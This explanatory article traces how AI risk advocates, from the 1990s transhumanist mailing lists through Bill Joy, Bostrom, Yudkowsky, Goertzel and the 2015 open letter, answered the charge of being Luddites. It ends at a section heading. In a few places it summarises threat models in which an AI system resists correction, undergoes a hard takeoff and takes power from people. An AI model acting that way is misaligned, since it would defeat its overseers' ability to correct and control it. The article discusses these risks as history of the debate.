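# How AI Risk Advocates Have Handled Being Called Anti-Technology

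## What does it mean to call someone anti-technology?

AI risk advocates are people and groups who publicly argue that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe and that someone should act to prevent it. Some want more research on making AI systems safe, some want governments to slow the field down, and some want a legal ban on the most capable systems. For over two decades, critics have accused them of opposing technological progress in general, with AI as just the current target. The accusation is an awkward fit because many of the earliest advocates were technology enthusiasts.

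The oldest word for the accusation is Luddite, and people still use it. NPR's *Get with the times* (2026) quotes David Friedberg, a technology investor who advises the White House, dismissing the fear that AI will destroy jobs as "a Luddite idea". Friedberg added that events disprove the idea every day. Anyone can check that claim against the evidence, but the word Luddite adds a judgement about the sort of person who would hold the idea.

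### The Luddites and their machines

The Luddites were skilled textile workers in the English Midlands and North who broke machines in bursts between 1811 and 1816, though the worst of the destruction was over by 1813. They signed their threatening letters with the name Ned Ludd, an apprentice who is said to have smashed his knitting frame with a hammer but probably never existed.

*Writings of the Luddites* (Binfield, 2004) dates the first Luddite attack to 11 March 1811 in Arnold, a village near Nottingham. The attackers were framework knitters, who made stockings on frames that most of them rented from their employers. They objected to the use of wide frames to make flat cloth, which employers had cut up and sewn into cheap stockings. Workers could run the frames for this without the seven-year apprenticeship that the law required. *'Engines of Mischief'* (Randall, 2006) points out that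 knitters had long used the same frames to make pantaloons without dispute. In the weeks before the Arnold attack, the knitters had disabled frames by pulling out only a few wires. At Arnold they smashed about fifty, and by the end of the month a meeting of employers was recommending a return to the old rates of pay.

Hobsbawm (1952), in *The machine breakers*, called workers' destruction of machinery "collective bargaining by riot". Knitters were scattered across dozens of villages, had no strike funds and could not easily stop others from taking their work, but breaking an employer's frames guaranteed a stoppage. On Hobsbawm's reading, the Midland Luddites did not object to new machinery at all.

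That reading does not apply to Yorkshire. The croppers there trimmed woollen cloth with hand shears weighing forty or fifty pounds, and the shearing frame mechanised the skill they lived by. In one letter they ordered an owner to pull down "those detestable Shearing Frames" or have his buildings burned. Randall calls resistance to labour-saving technology the one feature that all the Luddites shared, though he also thinks the modern meaning of "Luddite" misstates their attitude to machinery. The Luddites fought particular machines that threatened particular trades, so the popular correction that they objected only to the bosses is too simple. None of these historians describes them as enemies of machinery in general.

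The government sent 12,000 troops against the Luddites, more than Wellington had taken to the Iberian Peninsula in 1808, and executed several of their leaders. Binfield thinks the way the movement ended is evidence about its causes. It faded even though the machines stayed. Spies and soldiers contributed, but so did the end of wartime trade restrictions, cheaper food and wage concessions from some employers.

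### How the name became an insult

For more than a century, "Luddite" mostly meant a machine breaker of the 1810s. Randall blames the later sense, a blind hostility to technology and change, on the triumphalism of Victorian industry, but dictionary evidence suggests that this sense spread later. The earliest general use recorded in Wordorigins.org's *Luddite* (2025) is from a February 1947 column by George Sokolsky in the *Houston Chronicle*. He wrote, "I'm not suggesting that we assume a Luddite attitude toward atomic energy", and went on to ask for more regard for the social consequences of new devices. In this earliest known use of the modern sense, Sokolsky was rejecting the label because he wanted caution about one powerful technology without being taken for a crank.

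Edler's *Luddites and Luddism* credits the revival to the novelist C. P. Snow, whose 1959 lecture on the "two cultures" of science and literature described literary intellectuals as natural Luddites. The 1947 example shows that Snow didn't invent the general sense, but he may well have made it popular. In Google's count of words in printed books, use of "Luddite" grew about 300-fold between 1960 and 2000. Wordorigins.org attributes the growth to both computers and the wider meaning, and warns that the counts contain many errors. Some writers have since reclaimed the name as a compliment.

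### Four positions under one name

People who use the insult rarely say which of four quite different views they mean. Each has had real adherents outside AI.

- Opposing technology in general. Some neo-Luddites of the late twentieth century held that modern technology carries an inherent will to power that threatens human dignity, as Edler reports. Others wanted society to return to simpler tools.
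- Opposing one technology. In 1830 English farm labourers destroyed most of the threshing machines in the districts where they rose, because threshing by hand was their winter work. Some farmers agreed with them and left their machines out in the open for the crowd.
- Opposing the way people own or use a technology. Lancashire rioters in 1778–80 spared spinning jennies with 24 spindles or fewer, which a family could work at home. They broke the bigger ones, which suited only factories.
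- Wanting a technology later, or under conditions. From the middle of the nineteenth century, and more generally from the 1890s, British trade unions stopped trying to keep machines out. They bargained for union wages and standards for the people who ran them.

The last three examples come from Hobsbawm, who was writing about labour, not attitudes to progress, and the cases are less tidy than the list suggests. The crowds of 1830 also wrecked some factory equipment. A single person can hold several of these views, or move between them. The differences still matter in an argument, because wanting to delay a technology doesn't show that someone dislikes technology, and a delay may be unwise even if its supporters like technology.

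### What AI risk advocates fear, and what they ask for

People who warn about AI risk expect AI systems to soon outdo humans at nearly every task. Developers cannot yet reliably make such a system pursue the goals they intend, or look inside it to check. A capable system with the wrong goals could resist correction and take power from people, while an obedient one could help a terrorist build a biological weapon or a dictator repress a population. Competition makes these dangers worse, because a company or country that slows down to be careful may lose its lead. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, one of the leading AI developers, names loss of control, cyberattacks, bioterrorism and economic disruption as the main dangers. He also says his company has been accused of "doomerism" for talking about them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he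 argues that the odds of AI turning out well depend on how developers train and test their systems and on whether they are willing, or legally required, to hold a dangerous one back, so they are not fixed like the odds of a dice throw.

If the odds depend on what people do, what should they do? The table lists the usual answers, from least to most restrictive of development.

| Response | What its supporters ask for | What developers may still do |
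|---|---|---|
| Safety research | More work on understanding, testing and controlling AI systems | Build and release anything |
| Rules for release | Risk assessments, tests, audits or disclosure before a system reaches the public | Build anything, and release what passes |
| Slowdown | Slower growth of AI capabilities, which people in 2026 call pacing | Keep advancing at a lower speed |
| Hardware restraint | Limits on making, selling or using advanced computer chips, in order to slow or steer AI | Go as far as the available chips allow |
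| Pause | A halt for a set time, or until developers meet certain conditions | Use and study existing systems |
| Ban | A legal prohibition of a class of systems | Build systems outside that class |

The order is rough, since a ban on a narrow class of systems may leave more freedom than a pause on everything. Governments could use hardware restraint to enforce a slowdown, a pause or a ban. It ranks above a slowdown because a developer cannot just change its mind and speed up again, and because the limits also fall on chipmakers and their other customers. Hardware restraint can also slow one country's developers while leaving others free to go fast. In January 2026 Semafor reported on an earlier essay in which Amodei wanted controls on chip exports to China so that democracies could stay ahead of autocracies.

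Advocates often ask for several of these things at once. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists the five principles Amodei proposes for legislation. They begin with risk assessments, testing and outside evaluators working inside the companies. Next is a speed limit, meant to stop AI from fully taking over the work of improving itself, and the last is pacing the whole frontier.

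A person can hold any position in the table without opposing technology in general. Supporting a ban means opposing one technology, and every position above it accepts that technology with more or fewer conditions. A critic can fairly reply that conditions nobody can meet amount to a ban, and that a person who finds a reason to stop each new technology ends up opposing technology, whatever they call themselves. This reply leads to an older dispute about how much proof a restriction needs.

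### Precaution and its opponents

The precautionary principle is a rule for deciding about activities that may do harm while the science is still uncertain. It seems to have begun in German environmental policy, and it has no agreed wording. In the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments accepted a mild form, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no excuse for postponing cost-effective measures where serious or irreversible damage threatens. The later Wingspread Declaration is stricter because it does not require the harm to be serious, does not mention cost, and puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to go ahead with the activity.

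The philosopher Max More answered with a rival rule, the proactionary principle. More is a leading transhumanist, meaning that he thinks people should use technology to overcome limits such as ageing and disease. He drew up the rule after a 2004 meeting of the Extropy Institute, a transhumanist organisation. In *The Proactionary Principle*, More argues that freedom to innovate is valuable to humanity, so those who want to restrict it bear the burden of proof and must count the benefits that would be lost.

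Max More raised six objections to the precautionary principle. He argued that its supporters imagine the worst outcome of acting but no bad outcome of not acting. They neglect known dangers, many of them natural, in favor of hypothetical ones. They assume that regulation does no harm, although it can make a society poorer and therefore less healthy. They also overlook the benefits of technology and require innovators to prove safety. Finally, they bypass the common law, which holds people liable for injuries they cause in proportion to the risk they could have foreseen. He thought that widespread use of the principle would have prevented chlorinated water, electricity and X-rays. He also complained that its name lets "environmental activists and Luddites" pose as the protectors of ordinary people.

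These objections apply much more strongly to Wingspread than to Rio, where governments had already included a threshold of seriousness and a test of cost. More's own rule also allows restrictions when a harm is both probable enough and severe enough, puts risks to human life ahead of other risks, and gives irreversible harms priority over temporary ones. An AI risk advocate could accept all of that. The advocate's difficulty is that More also ranks proven threats above hypothetical ones and immediate threats above distant ones. The proactionary principle therefore settles little about AI until people agree on how likely the catastrophe is and how soon it might come. The revised *The Proactionary Principle* (2005) adds a requirement that decision makers set a date to review their decision, which would suit a temporary pause rather well.

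In *Knowing and acting*, Holbrook and Briggle (2013) compare the precautionary and proactionary principles as guides for policy. They describe a choice between resolving problems before acting and fixing them along the way. Most technologies have allowed people to fix problems along the way. When cars killed people, for example, engineers and lawmakers responded with seat belts. This approach depends on people surviving the first serious failure and still being able to correct it, which AI risk advocates doubt would happen with AI.

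### Why people run from a label

None of this explains why a mere name should worry anyone. Two ideas from sociology help.

Gieryn (1983), in *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, studied how scientists describe science in public. His first case is John Tyndall, a Victorian physicist who competed with the Church and engineers to win money and respect for his profession. Tyndall stressed experiment when he argued against clergymen. He encouraged a plan to direct the nation's prayers at one hospital and compare its death rates before and after, though nobody carried it out. He presented science as the theory behind inventions when his rivals were engineers, who could point to great machines built by self-taught men. Gieryn called this boundary work. A group defends its standing by saying who is outside it, and changes its account of the difference to suit the rival.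 An investor who calls a critic a Luddite is doing boundary work, and so was Sokolsky when he disowned the Luddites before asking for caution.

The other idea is stigma by association. Goffman (1963), in *Stigma and Social Identity*, observed that the discredit of a stigmatised person spreads to family and friends, weakening with each further connection, and that this gives people a reason to avoid or end such ties. The sociologists Elizabeth Pontikes, Giacomo Negro and Hayagreeva Rao measured the effect in 1950s Hollywood, where studios blacklisted some 300 suspected communists. According to a summary by Stanford GSB (2010), artists who were not blacklisted but had once worked with someone who was saw their chances of finding work fall by 13 percent, even when the joint work came before the blacklist. The fall was 20 percent for actors who had worked with a blacklisted writer, and 9 percent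 for artists who had won an Oscar. There is no comparable blacklist of people called anti-technology, so these figures do not apply to AI, but others plausibly have a similar incentive to keep their distance from them.

If that incentive is strong, we should expect AI risk advocates to avoid allies and proposals that look Luddite, whatever they think of the merits, and to do so more towards the bottom of the table. An advocate who believes that a ban would fail or backfire will behave the same way in public. Telling these motives apart requires private correspondence, later admissions, or a change of position after the label has become less damaging.

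### An outline in dates

- 1975: Biologists meet at Asilomar in California to agree on limits for their own research on recombinant DNA.
- 1990s: Transhumanists discuss the dangers of advanced AI on internet mailing lists.
- 2000: Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, calls for relinquishment, a decision not to develop certain technologies because of their dangers.
- 2014–2015: AI risk reaches a wide public.
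- 2022: The United States restricts exports of advanced chips to China. Effective accelerationism, a movement for advancing AI as fast as possible, begins online.
- 2023: An open letter asks AI developers for a six-month pause.
- September 2026: Amodei calls for pacing, in the essay that Chen (2026), in *Anthropic's CEO proposes a three-step plan to curb AI development*, reported on the 12th.
- November 2026: Amodei follows it with principles for legislation.

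## Why did the first people to worry about AI see themselves as pro-technology?

People only worry that machines might outthink and overpower humanity if they believe such machines can be built. In the 1990s, most people who believed this were looking forward to it. They expected the same wave of inventions to cure disease, end ageing and open up space, and they had formed a movement to bring it about. The early warnings about AI came largely from members of that movement, who called their opponents "Luddites".

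### The mailing lists

Max More, the philosopher who later wrote the proactionary principle, helped start the magazine *Extropy* in 1988. It grew into the Extropy Institute, named after a made-up opposite of entropy. More's principles for the group included "strongly affirming the value of science and technology". In a press release, *Extropy Institute responds to Bill Joy* (2000), he described the institute as a network for people who want to use technology to live longer, become more intelligent and improve society. Much of the group's activity took place on an email list called Extropians.

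Two other groups drew on the same people. The philosophers Nick Bostrom and David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998. Its *Transhumanist FAQ*, which began in the 1990s with the Extropy Institute as a source, had close to a hundred contributors. One was Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist who also started SL4, a smaller email list meant for people who were no longer startled by even the wildest visions of the future. The name stood for "Shock Level Four", the top of a scale he had devised to rank such visions by how startling they are.

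On 14 March 2000 the Extropians had a thread called "Luddites are everywhere!" A member named John had found a *Wired* article whose author feared nanotechnology, genetic engineering and computers smarter than people. John thought it "pretty standard Luddite stuff" and was surprised only that the author was Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. More (2000), in *Re: Luddites are everywhere!*, did not object to the word "Luddite". He replied that he had not read the article yet and offered to pass members' criticisms on to Joy.

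The same circle was already discussing runaway AI, which it treated as one more engineering problem on the way to a future it wanted. In May 2000 the Foresight Institute, a Californian non-profit that promotes nanotechnology and plans for its dangers, held a weekend meeting. Its programme, *Spring 2000 Senior Associates Gathering* (2000), describes a session in which participants were asked to assume that human-level AI would arrive within 5 to 30 years and would redesign itself. Peter Voss, who led the session, found it hard to see how anyone could contain or outsmart such a system, and asked whether anyone could guide its goals. Other sessions covered life extension ("Let's not be the last generation to die") and escaping telecommunications rules by starting afresh in Tonga.

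### Yudkowsky's Good Guys and Bad Guys

In *Raised in Technophilia*, Yudkowsky (2008) describes how a pro-technology outlook shaped his thinking. At nine, he read Jerry Pournelle's *A Step Farther Out*, a response to writers who predicted famine and exhausted resources. He came away seeing history as a long fight between the Good Guys, the scientists and engineers who had raised living standards since the Dark Ages, and the Bad Guys, who had opposed smallpox vaccination, anaesthetics in childbirth and steam engines.

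He especially disliked people who claimed the middle ground, whom he called "pretenders to Deep Wisdom". In his telling, they declared that technology was good when properly regulated and set up solemn committees. By his own account, he became "allergized" to anyone who said that technology has risks as well as benefits. He assumed that such people wanted either easy approval or a way to regulate the technology out of existence.

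In 2008 Yudkowsky still thought the aversion to regulation had a basis in fact, citing drug approval as evidence. Thalidomide had caused about 10,000 birth defects worldwide but only 17 in the United States, where regulators had kept it off the market. People remember successes like that, but Yudkowsky contrasted it with an estimate that the longer American approval process prevents 5,000 casualties a year by screening out harmful drugs and causes at least 20,000 to 120,000 by delaying good ones. By that estimate, the delays cause at least 4 to 24 times as many casualties as the screening prevents, not counting the effect of drugs that companies never develop because approval is too slow and expensive.

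One reader pointed out that the estimate omits the fraudulent and useless medicines that nobody tries to sell because a regulator exists. Another objected to generalising from medicine to all technology, and added that past experience cannot account for the growing destructive power of new inventions. A third had never thought of technology as a single thing to be for or against. This last comment is the most fundamental, because Yudkowsky's two sides exist only if people must support or oppose vaccines, steam engines and self-copying machines together.

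Yudkowsky's own confidence first wavered in 1997 or 1998, during an online argument about molecular nanotechnology, the proposed use of molecule-sized machines to build products atom by atom. Enthusiasts worried that some of these machines might copy themselves without limit, and argued about whether attack would be easier than defence. Some of his fellow technophiles said defence would be easy and talked of unassailable diamond-like walls. Yudkowsky replied that diamond does not withstand a nuclear weapon, and that people could not even secure computer networks, where they control every one and zero. By the end of the argument he had realised for the first time that the survival of intelligent life was at stake.

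Yudkowsky had already been planning to build AI as fast as possible. In *Raised in Technophilia*, he writes that he then found a new reason for the same plan and decided to go "full steam ahead on AI, so as to develop it before nanotechnology". He regards this as a failure of thought, because he had told himself that attachment to the benefits must have blinded him to the danger of nanotechnology, yet he kept nearly every conclusion he had reached while blind. Slowing down was especially hard to consider because any departure from charging ahead "felt like joining the pretenders to Deep Wisdom".

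This is one man's memory, written ten years later in a series about his past mistakes, and he may have simplified the story to fit the lesson. It is still useful evidence because he was admitting something against his own interest, that loyalty had influenced his thinking on the question to which he had devoted his career.

### Joy asks for a halt

Bill Joy had better credentials as a technologist than almost anyone on the lists. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) cites his work on the Berkeley version of the Unix operating system, the Java programming language and three microprocessor designs, then writes, "I trust it is clear that I am not a Luddite."

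Bill Joy traced his alarm to a hotel bar in the autumn of 1998, where he met Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who predicted that humans would merge with their machines. Kurzweil gave him part of a forthcoming book. One passage described people becoming so dependent on intelligent machines that turning them off would amount to suicide. Joy found it persuasive, then turned the page and learned that its author was Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs had killed three people and gravely injured a friend of Joy's. Joy wrote that Kaczynski was clearly a Luddite, but that "simply saying this does not dismiss his argument".

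Joy compared genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics to nuclear weapons. Building a bomb had required rare materials and protected information, but these technologies would need neither, so a small group with the right knowledge could cause mass destruction. Their products could also copy themselves, so a single accident or attack might spread without limit. Companies rather than governments were developing them, and there was no profit in publicising the dangers. He expected computers to be a million times as powerful by about 2030 as they were in 2000, enough for robots that could displace humanity.

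Joy considered two ways to escape the danger and rejected both. People might leave Earth, but most would stay behind and the settlers might take the problem with them. Engineers might build shields, such as the nanotechnological immune system that Eric Drexler, the pioneer of the field, had proposed for the biosphere. Joy thought such a shield could malfunction and attack the biosphere itself. That left relinquishment, which he defined as limiting the development of technologies that are too dangerous "by limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge".

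To show that his proposal could work, Joy pointed to biological weapons, which the United States gave up unilaterally before the international convention of 1972. Its leaders had reasoned that such weapons were hard to create but easy to copy, so inventing them would mostly arm others. He admitted that verification would be harder for commercial technologies, and would need inspections on an unprecedented scale, new protection for trade secrets, some loss of privacy, and engineers willing to report their employers. The precedent was weaker than he allowed, because the 1972 convention provided no inspectors and the Soviet Union ran a large secret biological weapons programme after signing it. But Joy was proposing a policy, and had considered how to enforce it and what its drawbacks would be, so he had good reason to deny that he was attacking technology as such.

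The denial only partly worked. Some people on the Extropians list welcomed the article. Clements (2000), in *Re: Luddites are everywhere!*, thought nobody could stop the technology but expected the article to be a watershed, because a famous engineer was telling the public that "This Stuff is Real". Fifteen years later, the science fiction writer Robert Sawyer (2015), in *Bill Joy, 15 years on*, still called the article a "famous antitechnology manifesto".

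### What the enthusiasts answered

Max More replied to Joy in May 2000 with Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future*. He placed Joy in a centuries-old line of "theocrats, autocrats, and technocrats" who had attacked the pursuit of knowledge.

The first argument was that relinquishment could not work. Six billion people would never agree to give up technologies that promised wealth, health and military power, and the world had failed to contain nuclear weapons, which are easier to detect. A partial halt would be worse than none, since responsible developers would obey it and leave development to people "full of hatred, resentment, and authoritarian ambition". Max More wanted open societies to develop the technologies faster, so that they would have defences before anyone attacked them.

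More also argued on moral grounds that disease and ageing were already killing everyone, one at a time, and that a halt would prolong this. He was unusually open in this debate about ranking something above survival. He wrote that even if relinquishment did improve humanity's odds of survival, it would not be the most ethical choice for someone who values knowledge and progress enough.

Yet he accepted that people might voluntarily give up particular dangerous designs where safer ones existed. He called runaway AI a real danger, far greater than genetic engineering, and said transhumanists had to keep working on it. He proposed that humans absorb machine intelligence as it improved, so that there would be no separate species of machine to fight.

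Kurzweil agreed with Joy more than their reputations suggest. In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) says that he shared Joy's fears and often defended him against critics who thought the technologies impossible. The two differed over how much to give up. Kurzweil rejected giving up all technology, as Kaczynski wanted, or a whole field, but he did not reject giving up specific designs. He argued that nanotechnology continued a general trend toward making things smaller, so there was no single project to stop, and that a ban would drive the work underground to people unconstrained by ethics or regulation.

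Ray Kurzweil supported what he called "fine-grained" relinquishment. Engineers could refuse to build anything able to copy itself in a natural environment, or could make each device fetch its copying instructions from a secure central server. He also wanted regulators and police surveillance. He cited computer viruses as a hopeful precedent, estimating that they did less than a tenth of one per cent as much harm as computers and networks did good. He expected society to respond much more forcefully to something lethal. That may be right, but people learned to fight computer viruses by surviving thousands of them, and Bill Joy feared a replicator that would leave nobody alive to study it.

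John Seely Brown, who ran Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, and Paul Duguid, a social researcher at Berkeley, disagreed with both technology's enthusiasts and its pessimists in *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists* (2000). They called Joy "no luddite" but accused him of the same tunnel vision as the enthusiasts. In the 1950s, they recalled, optimists expected a nuclear plant in every home and pessimists expected apocalypse. Then protesters, regulators, worried neighbours and treaties slowed the development of nuclear power almost to a halt. Consumers and campaigners were doing the same to genetically modified food.

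Brown and Duguid's forecast about AI has dated badly, since they thought computer science was about as far as ever from matching a five-year-old's language and common sense. Their social argument has lasted better, and it should have troubled More and Kurzweil as much as Joy. If ordinary politics had already slowed two powerful technologies without universal agreement, it was too hasty to say that "nobody can stop it". Brown and Duguid also observed that a warning can prevent what it predicts, because people who hear it may act, and on this view Joy's part was to sound the alarm.

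Michael Dertouzos, a computer scientist at MIT, doubted that anyone could choose which technologies to relinquish. He argued that people cannot agree even in hindsight whether cars have been good for society, so they can hardly judge an invention in advance. The Foresight Institute's news site posted this as *MIT's Dertouzos replies to Bill Joy*, from its "relinquishment-regarded-as-harmful" department.

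### Guidelines in place of a ban

The Foresight Institute had already drafted its own alternative. In February 1999 it gathered Drexler and a dozen others in Monterey to write safety rules for nanotechnology, and they were still debating whether the draft was fit to publish when Joy's article appeared. The institute invited Joy to discuss it in May 2000. According to the institute's *Foresight Guidelines*, he made several useful suggestions, including requiring developers to carry insurance. The revised draft came out in June.

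Under the guidelines, no artificial replicator should be able to copy itself in an uncontrolled natural environment. Designers should make each device depend on an artificial fuel or "vitamin" that does not exist in nature, give it an expiry date, and encrypt its blueprint so that a copying error would scramble it. Companies would mostly police themselves, and those that complied would get cheaper insurance. The guidelines were modeled on the rules for recombinant DNA research that biologists had accepted in the 1970s.

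The drafters declined to endorse any treaty. They argued that a ban that was 100 per cent effective could in theory remove the danger, but one that was 99.99 per cent effective would leave the remaining 0.01 per cent to develop the technology alone. Foresight Institute's *Foresight Publishes Guidelines for Development of Nanotechnology* (2000) quotes Ralph Merkle, a leading nanotechnologist, who called vigorous research essential "to pre-empt secret development by undemocratic regimes".

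The 0.01 per cent who would evade a ban would also ignore a voluntary code, and so defeat the guidelines. The argument favours guidelines only if continued research gives everyone else a working defence in time, which Joy denied and Yudkowsky had doubted since the diamond walls. The drafters seem to have partly recognised this, because they hoped that later versions would become specific enough to enforce by law, with random inspections and stiff penalties.

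### Extinction without a halt

Bostrom gave the enthusiasts a more careful way to hold both views. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) defines an existential risk as one that could wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He thought it would be misguided to put the total probability of such a disaster below 25 per cent. Among the sudden ways to go extinct, he ranked a badly programmed superintelligence fourth, behind deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war and the shutdown of a computer simulation we might be living in.

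Under the second half of the definition, Bostrom also counted permanent "technological arrest" as an existential disaster, though the definition leaves room for a long delay. He believed that humanity's potential included becoming "posthuman", with abilities far beyond ours, so a civilisation that survived forever at its present level would have lost most of that potential. He also imagined a fundamentalist religious or ecological movement taking over the world and ending progress for good. He argued that technology causes the greatest risks, but that without it there is no chance of avoiding disaster.

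Bostrom proposed a policy of differential technological development, which means holding back dangerous technologies while speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of others. In biology, that meant developing vaccines and sensors before weapons. He reached this view because he thought bans probably couldn't prevent a feasible technology with large commercial potential, particularly one that needed no rare materials or large factories. But he thought governments and researchers could still affect which technologies came first.

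He then applied the idea to AI and concluded that getting superintelligence early was desirable. He argued that humanity would have to face its dangers at some point anyway, and that a friendly superintelligence could help build defences against nanotechnology, while nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer.

Whether superintelligence should come before nanotechnology depends partly on how much safer a delay would make it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each technology carries a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe, and that having superintelligence first would cut the risk from nanotechnology to 5 per cent. The chance of surviving both is then 0.80 × 0.95, or 76 per cent, if superintelligence comes first, and 0.80 × 0.80, or 64 per cent, if nanotechnology does. But if the extra years also let researchers cut the risk from superintelligence to 5 per cent, the slower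 order gives 76 per cent as well, and any further gain in safety makes waiting the better choice. Bostrom points out that we must face the danger sooner or later, but its size may depend on when we do.

The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000, tried to put the same ordering into practice. ("Singularity" was the movement's word for the upheaval that smarter-than-human minds would bring.) In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky tried to describe the design features that would make an AI benevolent. If the institute could work out such a design and someone built it before anyone built a careless one, the friendly system could deal with later dangers. When some 600 people attended the institute's second Singularity Summit, Reason (2007) reported that the institute's chief goal was to make sure that any smarter-than-human AI would be friendly.

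Supporters of this plan could believe that AI might kill everyone and still work on designing it, without having to side with the Bad Guys. The plan also tied AI safety closely to transhumanist hopes, and critics later held that connection against the whole field.

### Goertzel and the "Scary Idea"

The plan made people who were building AI in other ways uncomfortable. Ben Goertzel chaired Novamente, a company working towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the broad abilities of a person. He also advised the Singularity Institute and liked its summits. When he blogged about his project in the autumn of 2010, people the institute had influenced left hostile comments. He answered in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* (Goertzel, 2010).

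In the post as republished by IEET, a transhumanist think tank, he states the idea in terms of his own work: if he or anyone else trying to build advanced AGI succeeded, they would be "highly likely to cause an involuntary end to the human race" unless they had first proved their system safe. This implied that practical AGI projects like his should wait for a theory that did not yet exist. For AI researchers, this was close to the relinquishment that transhumanists had rejected ten years earlier, and it now came from fellow transhumanists.

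*Ben Goertzel* (2010), a discussion page on the forum LessWrong, quotes Goertzel's reconstruction of the reasoning. In this argument, an AGI without a provably friendly design would probably have a "hard takeoff", a very rapid rise to superhuman ability. Most possible minds do not share human values, which are complex and easily spoiled, so the resulting system would probably not care to keep people around. Goertzel thought the conclusion followed from the premises, but he rejected the premises. He also asked what "provably" could mean, since a mathematical proof applies to the real world only through assumptions that somebody has to judge reasonable. He still agreed that advanced AGI carried significant risks.

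Replies appeared on LessWrong, which had grown up around Yudkowsky's essays. One reader said Goertzel had misunderstood the worry about fragile values. In this reader's view, the institute mainly feared that programmers would fail to install human values in the first place, while Goertzel had described a fear that roughly human values would drift later. Another asked how he could accept that an uncontrolled explosion of intelligence might destroy everything we value, yet not understand why his project alarmed people. A third suspected that the institute had originally wanted to build friendly AI first because it distrusted everyone else, and only later came to doubt that it could trust itself. Not all of Goertzel's critics thought the institute had made its case well, and on 1 November someone posted a list headed *What I would like the SIAI to publish*.

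The quarrel was between people who shared a favorable view of technology. When Luke Muehlhauser, then the institute's director, took it up again with Goertzel in *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012), he began with what they agreed on. Both thought that involuntary death is bad and that the right technology can prevent it, that people can improve themselves by merging with machines, and that humanity is on a risky course.

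### Loyalty or argument?

Yudkowsky's confession is the clearest evidence that some of this strategy came from wanting to be on technology's side. He kept his conclusion after losing his original reason for it, and he remembered the feeling that stopped him from reconsidering. He had absorbed the insult so thoroughly that he applied it to positions he might otherwise have taken, but he does not describe fearing what outsiders would call him. The public texts of this period offer little sign of advocates who privately favoured a ban and kept quiet to protect their reputations. The nearest is Bostrom's assurance, when he brought his paper to the nanotechnologists in Foresight Institute's *Paper Analyzes Human Extinction Scenarios*, that the point was not "to welter in gloom and doom".

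Bostrom is also the best evidence on the other side. In the same 2002 paper, he argued that if one country insisted on developing dangerous nanotechnology without adequate regulation, other countries might have to use force to prevent catastrophe. He wanted temporary limits on the technology with thorough monitoring, and he thanked Bill Joy for discussions. Someone anxious to avoid looking like an enemy of progress would be unlikely to defend preemptive force, so his doubts about bans seem to have been about enforcement, as he said.

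More's case is harder to classify because his argument came from his pro-technology identity. Someone who expects technology to end ageing within a few decades has far more to lose from a delay than someone who does not, and can rationally oppose a halt for that reason. Joy did not share this hope and thought near-immortality a poor utopia and dangerous to pursue, so he had less to lose from a halt. Both men were proud technologists, and their different hopes for technology explain their disagreement better than any difference in loyalty to it.

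Habit seems to have mattered most in the step from nanotechnology to AI. The objection to bans was strongest for microscopic machines that a small group might one day make without rare materials or a large factory. More nevertheless called efforts to prevent AI development futile, Bostrom recommended early superintelligence, and neither asked separately whether governments could slow AI. Computers powerful enough to matter might have needed the large factories that Bostrom had singled out in his own test, a possibility that advocates of limits on hardware later took up.

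## How did researchers answer the charge when AI risk became public?

The advocates who had worried about AI the longest changed how they presented themselves shortly before the public began to listen. In December 2012, Singularity University, a Californian training organisation, took over the Singularity Institute's annual summit, and the institute agreed to change its name so that people would stop confusing the two. It became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in January 2013.

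Confusion led the institute to drop its old name, and comments from researchers shaped the new one. MIRI (2013) told its supporters that researchers had said during its market research that they could feel awkward working somewhere with a name that sounded too narrow or "partisan". The institute therefore modelled its name on the general names of university laboratories. Researchers could now join without endorsing the idea of the Singularity, though the mission was still to ensure that smarter-than-human intelligence benefits society.

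### A letter that almost anyone could sign

Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* argued that work on the dangers of machines much more intelligent than people should start well in advance. Famous people with no ties to the old mailing lists soon gave similar warnings. The physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC that full AI "could spell the end of the human race", and Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes" (Financial Times, 2016). Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, also voiced concern.

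AI researchers used much milder language. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit founded the year before to reduce large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter, later printed in *AI Magazine* as *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015). The signatories recommended more research to make AI "robust and beneficial", explaining that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". The most negative phrase in the letter is "potential pitfalls". The attached research agenda, by Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016), begins with the hope that AI might help end disease and poverty.

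Nearly 7,000 people had signed the letter by the time the magazine went to press, including the three founders of the AI company DeepMind and the leading researchers Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun. The letter did not ask anyone to slow down. Yudkowsky and Goertzel had been on opposite sides of the quarrel over the "Scary Idea", but they could both sign because the letter did not say how great the danger was.

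Journalists reported it as a warning anyway. Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* complained that news outlets had turned an "intentionally optimistic" document into a call to rein in AI research.

In *What AI Researchers Say About Risks from AI*, published in May 2015, FLI's Viktoriya Krakovna recommended a review of researchers' opinions by the blogger Scott Alexander. He had found that sceptics repeatedly said human-level AI was nowhere near and anyone who demanded bans on AI research was "an idiot". Alexander agreed with both points, and said that the leaders of the AI risk movement did too. Krakovna found this agreement encouraging. It did bring the two camps closer together, but by letting both look down on supporters of a ban.

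### The Luddite Award

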